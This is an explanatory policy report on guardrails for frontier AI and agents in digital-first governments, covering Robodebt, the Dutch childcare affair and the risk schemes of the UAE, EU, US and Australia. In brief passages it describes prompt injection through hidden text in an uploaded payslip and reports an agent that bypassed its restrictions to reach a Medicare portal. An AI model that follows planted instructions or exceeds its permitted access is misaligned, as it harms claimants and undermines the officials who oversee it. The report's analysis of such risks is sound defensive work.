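# Guardrails for frontier AI in digital-first governments

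## What is a digital-first government, and what changes when it adopts frontier AI?

A digital-first government designs its services for online use by default and builds shared digital systems to support them. In South Korea, Denmark, Estonia and the United Kingdom, for example, people can file a tax return or renew a licence on a website or in an app, and government offices increasingly rely on the same login and records. Many digital-first governments have now added AI models that answer questions, draft documents and, more recently, carry out tasks. Guardrails are the limits that governments and lawmakers place on these AI systems, and they have to fit digital systems that were largely built before the AI was added.

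### What a digital-first government builds

A person who moves home in the UK has to contact ten separate organisations, according to the UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025). Digital-first governments try to reduce that number to one by using shared software that the OECD calls digital public infrastructure.

The most visible piece of a digital-first government is a single entry point. Belgium's MyGov.be app, for instance, holds documents from federal, regional and local authorities, an official inbox and a login for other public services. The entry point relies on a digital identity, which gives people one secure way to prove who they are to any office. Denmark's version, MitID, is a joint project of the state, the regions, the municipalities and the banks, so the same login opens a tax account and a bank account. The least visible piece is a data exchange layer,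 shared software through which public bodies (ministries, agencies and local authorities) request records from one another under common security rules. It lets a government follow what the OECD calls the once-only principle, which means that people give a piece of information once, and the next office that needs it asks the office that has it.

Most of this exists on paper, and much of it in practice. The OECD's *Strengthening digital public infrastructure and data governance* (2026) reports that the average member country has 74% of the core components in place, but only 63% of its public institutions are connected to the national data-sharing system. Use of digital identity varies even more, from over 90% of the population in nine countries to fewer than half in twelve. A claimant may therefore have a working login and still have to upload a payslip, because the benefits office has no link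 to the tax office.

The UK's "digital by default" programme progressed unevenly. It grew out of a 2010 review by Martha Lane Fox, then the government's digital champion. The *Government Digital Strategy* (2013) defined the goal as services "so straightforward and convenient that all those who can use them" would choose to, without excluding people who cannot. At the time, central government ran more than 650 transactional services, and officials expected to save £1.7 to £1.8 billion a year by moving them online. The programme quickly built a single entry point, GOV.UK, which opened in October 2012 and replaced 1,882 separate websites within three years.

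Identity and shared records took far longer. In 2021 people still faced 44 different accounts and ways to prove who they were, and in January 2025 47% of central government services had no digital route at all. Some of the others were only partly digital. People can apply online for Pension Credit, a top-up for poorer pensioners, for example, but caseworkers then retype the answers into several old systems. There has been real progress since. A ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2026) reported that 13.2 million people had proved their identity through GOV.UK One Login, the common account, by October 2025. The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023) counted 11 cross-government digital strategies in 25 years, and the Institute for Government, a London think tank, judged that the 2026 roadmap resembles earlier strategies and lacks an adequate path to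 delivery.

The OECD's Digital Government Index, which runs from 0 to 1, is the usual reference for comparing countries. The average rose from 0.61 in 2023 to 0.70 in 2025, according to the OECD's *Digital Government Index and Open, Useful and Re-usable Data Index* (2026). Korea leads with 0.95, followed by Australia (0.88), Portugal (0.86) and the UK (0.84). Germany and the United States are not included.

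These OECD scores cover governments' strategies, standards, institutions and shared tools, but not how many services are online or how many people use them. The UK can therefore rank fourth with nearly half of its central services still offline. The 2025 scores cover policies only up to the end of 2024, before the agent programmes described below. AI was already one of the weaker areas. The OECD attributed the low average for "proactiveness", the anticipation of people's needs, partly to how governments used and governed AI.

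### Frontier models and agents

Frontier AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are among the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. This report calls the firms that develop them AI companies, whether or not they sell anything to a government. A department used to buy one program for tax and another for parking permits, but a single general-purpose model can both summarise a court ruling and write software. Xavier (2026) argues in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that this breadth makes such systems harder to evaluate and makes it harder to say who is responsible for them.

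On its own, a model only produces output, such as the text in a chat window. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act on other systems, for example by filing a form or changing a record. According to Mynavi News' *政府職員18万人がAIエージェントを自作へ、デジタル庁「源内」は何ができる？* (2026), Japan's Digital Agency planned to offer its officials a tool from about December 2026 that can carry out tens to hundreds of steps in sequence, including opening files, running commands and fetching web pages.

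The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found that governments in 35 of 36 member countries used some form of AI, most often in internal processes (86% of countries) and public services (75%), and much less in policymaking (36%). Those figures include older and narrower systems. Only 64% of the countries used generative AI, the kind that writes text, and they used it mostly for drafting, searching and summarising.

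Moving from older software to frontier models and agents changes three things. The most basic change is that written rules no longer determine the output. In a conventional benefits system, a programmer turns the law into code, such as a rule that refuses a claim if savings exceed the limit. The same claim gets the same result every time, and a lawyer can check the code against the statute. A frontier model has no such rule to check. Its output depends on a vast set of numbers adjusted during training, and the wording may differ from one run to the next. Its abilities are also uneven. Xavier, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, notes that leading systems excel in difficult fields but still fail at some kinds of counting, so a high benchmark score does not show that a model will be reliable inside an institution.

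Fixed rules can also produce unlawful results. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple formula to raise unlawful welfare debts, but somebody could find the formula and show that it was wrong. A rule still looks like the better tool when officials can write the test down as one. The case for a frontier model is stronger when the input is messy, such as letters, scanned contracts or a claimant's own account of what happened.

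The system can also act. A person can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent may already have changed a record by the time anyone notices its mistake. Governments are deliberately moving towards systems that act. In July 2026 the emirate of Ajman announced the United Arab Emirates' first trade licence renewal by an AI agent. The emirate's assistant also arranges with the municipality to renew the tenancy contract when the licence depends on it, according to WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026).

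An AI agent's ability to act also opens the way to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. The agent may then follow those instructions instead of its user's. At a benefits office, the hidden instructions could be a line of white text in an uploaded payslip.

Finally, an outside company builds and updates the most important part of the system. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, runs on the same model as Claude, according to *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025). The US portal America.gov uses Gemini. Governments have long bought technology from outside suppliers, and in 2023 the UK public sector spent £14.5 billion of its £26 billion digital budget on contractors, consultants and managed services. However, a contractor's benefits system is supposed to do what the department specified until the department orders a change.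 With a frontier model, the company chooses the training data, decides which requests the model should refuse and sets the date when a new version replaces the old one, usually for all its customers at once.

Governments' access to frontier AI can also lapse. The deal that gave US federal agencies Gemini for $0.47 per agency was due to expire on 15 November 2026, according to FedScoop's *Google launches Gemini for government services as new 'agentic solution'*.

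Governments can reduce their dependence on an AI vendor. The Decoder's *UK government taps Anthropic AI to help citizens find jobs* reports that Anthropic's engineers are working alongside British officials so that the government can eventually run its new GOV.UK assistant itself. The underlying model would presumably still be Anthropic's. Open-weight models reduce dependence further because their developers publish the trained parameters. A ministry can run a copy on its own machines and decide when to replace it, although someone else still trained the model. The OECD counts better control over data and less dependence on a single vendor among the reasons to choose an open-weight model.

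### Three kinds of guardrail, and one benefit claim

The OECD's *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI* uses "guardrails" broadly, to cover binding and non-binding rules, transparency processes and accountability mechanisms. To judge whether a guardrail will hold, it is more useful to ask whether it depends on software, the way an office works, or the law.

Suppose a woman loses her job and applies online for help with her rent. The benefits office uses an AI agent that reads her form, requests her income record from the tax office and drafts a decision. Most frameworks would treat this use as high-risk, meaning that errors can seriously harm people's rights, safety or livelihood. If the office wrongly refuses her claim, she could lose her flat.

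A technical guardrail is a limit built into the software. For example, an AI agent's account can read an applicant's income record but cannot change it or release a payment, whatever instructions the documents contain. An administrative guardrail is a rule about how the office works, such as requiring a caseworker to read the file and sign before any refusal goes out, and a manager to recheck a sample of approvals every month. A legal guardrail is a right or duty that a court can enforce. The applicant is entitled to reasons and to an appeal, and the department is responsible for a mistake even if a company's model made it.

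The software limit, the caseworker and the appeal fail in different ways. The software limit works at any hour without supervision, but only against failures its builders anticipated. A caseworker who has time to look can notice problems nobody anticipated. The appeal is the strongest protection on paper, but it is also the slowest because it usually starts after the rent is overdue. These safeguards also depend on each other. A right to reasons is of little use without an audit log, which records who or what took each action, when, and under what permission. Similarly, requiring a caseworker's signature offers no protection if the agent can send the letter without it.

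Some guardrails exist by accident. Retyping Pension Credit claims wastes everyone's time, and an agent could end it, but the retyping also means that a person looks at the figures in each claim. An office that automates it loses that check, probably without having decided to, unless it adds a new one.

Real systems combine different kinds of guardrails. In a 53-page standard for its AI platform, Gennai, Japan's Digital Agency tells users to check what the AI produces, administrators to track use and cost, and developers to separate permissions and keep an audit trail. In Britain, the GOV.UK Chat team would like to show people the start of an answer before the rest is ready, which tested well with users. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the team would first have to redesign some of its safety guardrails, presumably because they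 can check only complete answers.

Across the OECD, general commitments are far more common than working controls. All 36 countries in the survey had some form of guardrail at the end of 2024. Only 14 required a risk assessment before a system went live, 12 had internal review committees, and 11 audited systems after launch.

### Officials' AI, public-facing AI and the citizen's own

The same claim can meet AI in three settings, and the government has less control in each than in the one before.

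Officials may use frontier AI at their desks. Governments tend to start there, partly because the state chooses the tool, sets the account's permissions and can train the person using it. Japan began giving agents to its officials in October 2026, in a programme meant for about 180,000 people. The public never sees this use, but it can still put them at risk. If a caseworker asks for a summary of a long file and the summary omits a doctor's letter, the omission may determine the outcome of the claim.

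AI can also serve the public directly. GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about official guidance, took 23,838 questions from 10,136 people in its first pilot and has been available in the GOV.UK app since a quiet launch on 26 March 2026, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026). The same team has begun to test assistants that complete tasks, starting with career advice for 16-to-24-year-olds. Anthropic says the assistant it is building for the government will guide people through official processes. The state still controls these tools but not the people using them, who may be confused, desperate or trying to break them.

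Citizens can also bring their own AI. The claimant might ask the assistant on her phone to fill in the form. Tax offices have dealt with something similar. More than two thirds of the 7.65 million Self Assessment transactions that Britain's tax authority received online in the early 2010s came through third-party software and service providers. The authority had accredited over 1,500 of these providers and built a dedicated channel for their software. A general-purpose agent needs neither accreditation nor a dedicated channel, because it can log in as the claimant and click through pages designed for a person. The benefits office may then have no way to tell whether she read the declaration at the end. This arrangement lacks delegated authority, meaning permission for an agent to do stated things for a named person, within limits and until that person withdraws it.

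Government systems may also be accessed by AI agents that neither officials nor claimants deployed. Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents* mentions an OpenAI agent that bypassed its restrictions and got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Rules about a government's own use of AI don't cover such an agent, so protection depends on the portal's security and on what the law requires of the company whose agent it was.

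## What went wrong when governments automated decisions before frontier AI?

In the 2010s, Australia and the Netherlands automated parts of their benefits systems with software far simpler than a frontier model. Both later had to compensate tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Australia's software calculated debts with a rule that the law did not allow. The Dutch tax authority used a statistical model that counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk to help choose which families to investigate.

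### How Robodebt invented debts

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly called Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. A royal commission (a public inquiry with strong legal powers) led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported on the scheme in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), on the legal blog barnoldlaw, reproduces much of the report's overview.

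The scheme grew out of a mismatch between two sets of income records. People on benefits declared their income every fortnight, while employers gave the tax office one total for a longer period, often the whole year. For years the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. Its officers picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for detailed pay records.

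Under Robodebt, the department's software found the discrepancy and the department wrote to the person, telling her to explain it online. If she did not respond, could not document her earnings or agreed with the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging. For any fortnight in which the averaged income was high enough to reduce the benefit, the software recorded an overpayment.

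A simplified rule, with round numbers instead of Australia's actual rates, shows the error. The benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. She claims the benefit only while out of work and correctly receives $600 each fortnight.

Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which the software averages to $1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. At that income, her entitlement would be 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = $175. The software therefore records an overpayment of $425 for every fortnight in which she received the benefit, or 13 × 425 = $5,525 in all, although she owes nothing.

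Averaging gives the right answer for some people. A man who earned $1,000 every fortnight, declared none of it and collected $600 would owe $425 for each fortnight. His annual total is also $26,000, so nobody can distinguish the two cases using only the tax record. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor at the Australian National University, suspected in 2017 that the department was averaging annual income but, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, thought that "they can't possibly have done that".

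### Why it was unlawful, and who had to prove what

Australia's Social Security Act 1991 ties a person's benefit to their actual income in each fortnight, because the benefit is meant to help people in the weeks when they earn little. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, pointed out that averaging income across fortnights conflicted with the Act. A February 2015 briefing to ministers still said the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March, the proposal on its way to cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary.

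Averaging also reversed the burden of proof. Officers had previously gathered evidence before raising a debt. Now the department presented a figure, and the recipient had to disprove it for periods up to five years in the past. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had closed. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online.

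Many people never replied. Only about 40% had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department had good reason to expect that most cases would end in averaging. By late January 2017 it had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Some of them had logged in and truthfully confirmed the annual total, without any warning that the software would use their answer to calculate a debt. The debt notices did not explain the calculation. The department could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the debt in the example to $6,077.50.

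The software also had ordinary bugs. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Even without these bugs, it would have quickly produced unlawful debts. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, and its officers used to review that many files in a year.

### What ended it, and what it cost

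By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many wrong debts, and the commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. It continued for almost three more years. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, accepted that the system's debts were accurate on the available information. When tribunal members overturned individual debts, the department corrected those cases but kept averaging income in others. In August 2018 a law firm's draft advice called the practice unlawful, but nobody had it finalised.

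Two recipients, Masterton and Amato, then went to the Federal Court. The department recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling on averaging. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence of steady income. The government settled Amato's case and accepted a court declaration to that effect. On 19 November 2019 it announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged data alone.

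The government had expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. Instead, it refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. An earlier Senate inquiry's report, *Accountability and justice*, put the number of people with unlawful debts at about 433,000, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims.

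Compensation for the harm came separately and is still under way. A first class action settlement paid out about $112 million in 2022. The recipients' lawyers went back to court in 2024, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million, according to *New robodebt class action settlement* by Services Australia (formerly the Department of Human Services). About 125,000 people registered for a share, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, so the average share is $3,800. People who chose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who asked for an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, more than a decade after the first debts.

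### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 it used a self-learning risk model to score applications, and officials manually checked those with high scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

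Officials, not the model, set the size of the debts, under a strict reading of the law that courts upheld until 2019. If a parent could not prove she had paid her full share of the costs, or if papers were missing, the authority could reclaim the whole year's allowance. Families with small errors received bills for tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021 and promised each recognised victim at least €30,000.

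The Dutch affair combined discriminatory selection with a harsh recovery rule. A model that ignored nationality would have spread the ruinous bills more evenly, while a milder recovery rule would have reduced the bills but still left foreign parents facing more checks. Robodebt's main fault was its calculation, which would have been unlawful even if the department had applied it to a random sample of Australians.

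The two faults also need different checks. A lawyer could find Robodebt's error in an afternoon by comparing its formula with the Social Security Act, without looking at any claimant's file. Discriminatory selection may not be visible in any one file, because the parent under investigation may have made a mistake. It shows up when someone compares how often the authority checks each group with how many errors it finds in that group.

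### The reforms Australia has not carried out

The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations. The two that deal most directly with automated decisions remain unfinished:

- The government should consider a single legal framework for automation in its services, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations on departmental websites, and publication of the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them.
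- It should consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical faults, fairness and bias.

The government accepted both recommendations, and the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) listed them as ongoing. It then held a public consultation on the framework, which closed in January 2025. In July 2026 ministers were still promising to "develop a framework" (Rowland, Wells and colleagues, *AI Consumer safety priorities*). In September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to carry out both recommendations. The bill would require human oversight and a power to override the system in high-risk decisions, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. A news report on Chaney's website, *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), says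 the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards.

The reform of data matching, the comparison of records that started every Robodebt case, is also incomplete. A year after the government's response, Services Australia reported that it had carried out all of its 26 recommendations except the one on governing its data matching with the tax office. The government had also marked as implemented a recommendation to get legal advice on these exchanges, but the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) found that the advice had not considered the 1990 law on matching tax file numbers. Services Australia asked its lawyers to look at that law too, and they had not finished by November 2025. The agency had published only 13 of its 32 data-matching protocols.

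Some narrower rules exist, though neither of the two described here creates an independent auditor. Drafting guidance in the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) requires express legislative authority when a system itself makes a decision under an Act. Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026) reports that, from 10 December 2026, agencies' privacy policies must also describe the kinds of significant decisions that software makes or substantially helps to make.

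Meanwhile, in November 2025, the Australian government made an assessment tool mandatory for deciding how much home support older people receive. Human assessors collected the information but could not override the result, even when the tool gave less support to someone whose health had worsened. The health department received 834 requests for internal review, iTnews reports in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. By September 2026, after an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, the government had agreed to a fix, but Chaney says it covers only results that are "clearly incorrect". The tool was introduced lawfully, and the law may have authorised its calculation, but Australia had still repeated a version of Robodebt's mistake, because staff who could see that a result was wrong had no power to change it.

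### What a frontier model would change

Robodebt's central error was to average people's annual income over 26 fortnights, which any software can do without AI. A frontier model with access to the Social Security Act would probably have flagged that this conflicted with the Act. But the government's own lawyers raised the conflict in 2014 and officials went ahead, so they would probably have ignored a model's warning too.

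A frontier model could have helped more with the individual investigations that averaging replaced. The government chose averaging largely because those investigations were expensive. An AI agent could read photographed payslips, draft a request to an employer and sort the earnings into fortnights at a fraction of the cost, while ordinary code did the arithmetic. In the example above, proof of the woman's last day at work would have been enough to prevent the debt. Cheaper investigations are a good argument for using the newer technology, as long as the department still has to find the evidence before it claims the money.

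When a payslip is missing, a model may fill in a plausible figure instead of reporting the gap. Such errors could be harder to undo than Robodebt's. Because all the averaged debts shared one fault, the government could identify them and cancel them together after the court's declaration. If a model misread 400,000 files in different ways, no single ruling would settle them. Somebody would have to reopen each file, and without an audit log they might not know which figures came from a document and which from the model.

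Robodebt's notices explained nothing. A frontier model could easily turn a calculation into a clear letter, but it could also write a convincing letter for a debt that does not exist, and the recipient may be less likely to challenge that than a bare demand. A template that prints the actual fortnightly figures seems safer.

Even a paper scorecard can select people in a discriminatory way, for example by adding points for a foreign passport. The usual remedy is to delete the nationality field, but this is less effective with a frontier model, which can read whole files where names, birthplaces and the language of a letter hint at a person's origins. Officials can test for this by running the same file twice with only those details changed and comparing the scores. They would have to repeat the test whenever the AI company replaced the model.

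The largest change may be in which decisions governments try to automate. Robodebt automated a calculation. A 2026 bill on Australia's disability insurance scheme would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion and making judgements, according to iTnews. Conventional software is poorly suited to such decisions, but a frontier model will produce an answer to almost any of them. Robodebt's challengers could compare its formula with the Act, but someone challenging a model's judgement about how much care a disabled person needs would have no formula to compare.

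## Which public tasks should be closed to AI agents?

Many governments sort tasks by risk to decide which ones to give to AI. The United Arab Emirates, the European Union, the United States and Australia all do this, but only the Emirati scheme closes a broad class of ordinary administrative decisions to AI agents. Although the EU bans a few practices, such as social scoring, its rules, like the American and Australian ones, would let an agent stop a disabled person's benefit if the public body met extra conditions.

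### The Emirati red line

In October 2026 Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister of state for artificial intelligence, said the federal government had chosen where to use agents by mapping every government service and considering how much harm a wrong decision could do. Gulf News' *Every federal AI agent will be monitored* reports that about 70% of the services could tolerate some AI, while in the other 30% the risk of a mistake exceeded what the government would accept. The government wants agents to handle 50% of federal services within two years. If both figures count the same services, agents would have to handle about five in every seven of those that can tolerate some AI.

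The percentages are shares of services, not of the people who use them, so a permit that 50 companies need each year may count as much as a benefit that supports thousands of families. Al Olama gave passport renewal as an example of a low-risk task, according to Khaleej Times' *No $ sign on human life* (2026). Neither newspaper's account lists the excluded services, so outsiders cannot check the mapping.

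Under the strictest rule, no agent may make a decision that could affect someone's livelihood, "especially at this point, because we don't know the true capabilities of technology", Al Olama said. His reason suggests that the government could relax the rule as officials learn more. The institution that deploys an agent is responsible for any harm it causes, and each agent must log its actions in a central control tower.

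The April 2026 announcement of the programme contained no such limit. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, promised agents "for autonomous execution and decision-making" in half of government sectors and services. He also spoke of AI models that act "without human intervention". Al Olama's explanation of the target is the closest to an official reply. He said the government chose 50% because its mapping had found that only about 70% of services could tolerate AI. By that account, the two statements are compatible, since autonomy would apply only within the safer services.

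The incentives are harder to reconcile with the red line. Under the April framework, the government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they adopt agents, which gives ministers a reason to allow agents in borderline services.

The word "livelihood" also needs a definition. An agent in Ajman has already renewed a trade licence. The renewal did no harm, but a refusal could have closed the shop and left its owner with no income, so the licence plainly affects a livelihood. The renewal probably broke no rule, because Al Olama was describing federal services and Ajman is a single emirate.

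### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, starts from a system's purpose. Its Annex III lists particular uses in eight areas, including education, law enforcement, migration and essential public services, and a use in one of these areas is high-risk only if it is listed. The most important entry for welfare covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, as McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains. Other entries cover asylum applications, the reliability of evidence in criminal cases and the ranking of emergency calls.

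According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), adding a human decision-maker does not take a listed use out of the high-risk class. The Act does exempt systems with a limited role:

- a narrow procedural task;
- improving work that a person has already finished;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, with proper human review;
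- preparing for an assessment that someone else will make.

In the Commission's examples, software may sort visa documents into fixed folders, but it loses the exemption if it labels them "useful" or "less useful". It may show a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions, but not recommend a decision on the claim. A system that profiles people, by evaluating things like their health, finances or behaviour, can never use the exemption. These guidelines are a draft and will not be binding even when final, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out.

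A public body may use a high-risk system, but it has duties in addition to the provider's. Article 27 requires it to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment must cover how and how often the body will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm could follow, who will oversee it and how people can complain. The body must send the results to the national supervisory authority and register its use in an EU database, which is open to the public except for entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control.

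Hardly any of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), six days before the high-risk rules were due to start. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

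The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Article 27, which requires the rights assessment, is in Section 3, so it is also postponed to December 2027. The registration duty is in Section 5, but it depends on the classification rules in Section 1, so it is presumably postponed too. Until then, a European benefits office that deploys an agent has to follow data protection and administrative law, but not the AI Act's high-risk rules.

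### The American and Australian tests

The American rules for federal agencies come from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. An AI use is "high-impact" when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as a person's rights, safety or access to important services. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including deciding whether someone remains eligible for an ongoing benefit and detecting fraud against government services.

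For a high-impact use, an agency must test the system before launch and write an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who is not working on the project must review. It must then monitor the results, train the operators, provide human oversight, collect feedback and, where appropriate, offer people a human review and an appeal. OMB gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place or stop using the system. However, an agency's chief AI officer can approve a small, time-limited pilot without these practices, or waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or block critical operations. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver.

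In the United States, whether a use is high-impact depends largely on whether the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision. Human oversight alone does not take a use out of the high-impact category. But *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the federal personnel office (OPM), treats a use differently when an official independently reviews and evaluates the AI's output, because the official's own reasoning then justifies the decision. In Europe, an agent that recommends stopping a benefit would be high-risk no matter how carefully an official rechecked the file, while an American agency might argue that the same agent is not high-impact.

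OMB also excludes software that follows only human-defined rules from its definition of AI. Robodebt's averaging formula would have escaped the memorandum entirely.

Australia has no fixed list of tasks closed to AI agents. Its federal agencies rate each use themselves, under a policy that took effect on 15 December 2025, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025). The policy exempts defence and the intelligence agencies. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), an officer rates eight risks, including unfair discrimination, loss of access to services, harm to people and breaches of privacy. For each risk, the officer judges how likely the harm is and rates its consequences on a five-level scale from insignificant to severe. The highest of the eight ratings becomes the rating for the whole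 use.

If every risk is low, the assessment can end there. Otherwise the agency must complete a full assessment, narrow the use until the risk is low, or abandon it. For a high-risk use, the *AI use case impact assessment* from the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) requires the agency to put a board or senior executive in charge, report the use to the DTA and review it at least once a year. Agencies have until 30 April 2027 to deal with the systems they already run.

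The tool does not close any task by itself, although the general requirement for legislative authority still applies. Individual agencies can be stricter. For example, Australia's finance department refuses any use that still carries a medium or high risk after safeguards, according to a statement republished by ANU Cybernetics, a group at the Australian National University.

In New South Wales, a formula rather than an official now sets the risk rating for each use of AI. The formula uses an agency's answers to 16 questions on topics such as the system's autonomy, the data and the type of decision, according to Digital NSW's *AI for public servants*. The questions take about 15 minutes, whereas the previous assessment could take more than 40 hours. An independent committee then reviews the uses with the highest ratings.

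### Three tasks under the four schemes

The table applies the published rules to three tasks. Officials have confirmed only that Emirati agents may renew passports and that some already work in tax auditing. The other entries are interpretations.

| Task | UAE | EU | United States | Australia (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing a passport | Open to agents | Probably not high-risk | Probably high-impact if the AI decides | Probably low or medium risk |
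| Selecting a tax return for audit | Agents already work in tax auditing | Probably not high-risk | Unclear | Probably medium or high risk |
| Stopping a disability payment | Closed | High-risk, with duties from December 2027 | Presumed high-impact | Probably high risk, and generally needs authority in law |

The minister gives passport renewal as an example of a safe task, and it is not on the EU's list. The US presumption, however, covers decisions on requests for "critical federal services", which could well include passports. An Australian officer would probably see little danger in a late passport but would also have to consider privacy, since a breach could expose the photographs and identity details of millions of people.

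The most useful difference between the schemes is in how they treat tax audits. The preamble to the EU Act excludes the administrative work of tax authorities from the law-enforcement category, and no other entry on the high-risk list seems to cover it. Profiling does not change this, because it only removes the exemption for uses already on the list. A model that used nationality, like the Dutch one, would probably be high-risk if it scored claims for childcare benefits but not if it scored tax returns. Discrimination and data protection law would still forbid it. In the United States, an agency could argue that selecting a return for audit only opens an inquiry and decides nothing.

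All four schemes put stopping a disability payment in or near their highest category. Only the UAE forbids an agent to do it.

These results differ partly because the schemes use different criteria. Al Olama described the Emirati mapping in terms of severity, meaning the harm a wrong decision could do. Article 7 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to weigh severity, reversibility, the number of people affected and the system's autonomy before it changes the list, but nobody has to weigh them again for a particular system. The American test depends on the effect of the decision and the weight of the AI's output in it, not on how many people the decision affects or whether anyone can reverse it.

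Australia's federal tool rates severity, reversibility and the number of people affected on a single scale, which can lead to inconsistent ratings. The "severe" level for harm to people describes profound harm to broad sections of the public. Wrongly stopping 200 disability payments would cause profound harm but wouldn't affect a broad section of the public, so two conscientious officers could rate it differently. The guidance tells them to choose the higher rating when they disagree. New South Wales measures autonomy directly, while the federal tool uses it mainly to decide whether a system needs an assessment.

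### Where sorting by risk fails

A high-risk task can depend on the output of a low-risk one. Suppose an agent at a population registry misreads a flat number while processing a change of address. The benefits office receives the wrong address through the data exchange layer and writes to a disabled man, asking him to confirm his condition. The letter goes to a neighbour, and an ordinary rule suspends the man's payment because he has not replied, even though no agent made any decision about his benefit.

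The European Commission's draft guidelines partly address this problem by treating linked AI systems, including agents that work together, as one system if their combined purpose is high-risk. A company therefore cannot avoid the rules by dividing its product into parts that look harmless. But the registry's agent has a separate purpose and owner, so it would probably remain outside the high-risk class. Under the American test, its output would hardly be a principal basis for suspending the payment.

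Sorting tasks by type can hide differences in risk. According to the payments news site PYMNTS, a World Economic Forum study of 70 government functions found half of them ready for agents now, with document validation among the leading candidates. Checking the proof of address for a library card and checking the medical certificate for a disability claim are both document validation, but the risk depends on what happens when the agent rejects the document.

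Public bodies and companies also classify their own systems. In the EU, the provider decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption, without an independent assessment. American and Australian federal agencies rate the systems they want to use, so under these rules the department that wanted Robodebt would have rated it itself.

New South Wales offers some evidence of how self-assessment works. iTnews' *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk* reports that the state's auditor found gaps in the risk assessments for AI and automation at Revenue NSW, which collects fines. iTnews' *WA agencies made to check AI and automated decision tools' risks* reports that outside reviewers examined only 14 projects in the first year and a half of New South Wales' earlier scheme. The state's Ombudsman confirmed 275 AI and automated decision tools in the public sector. Many of these may have been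 low-risk or exempt, so the gap between 14 and 275 does not prove that agencies avoided review. The new formula removes some discretion, but agencies still supply the answers it uses.

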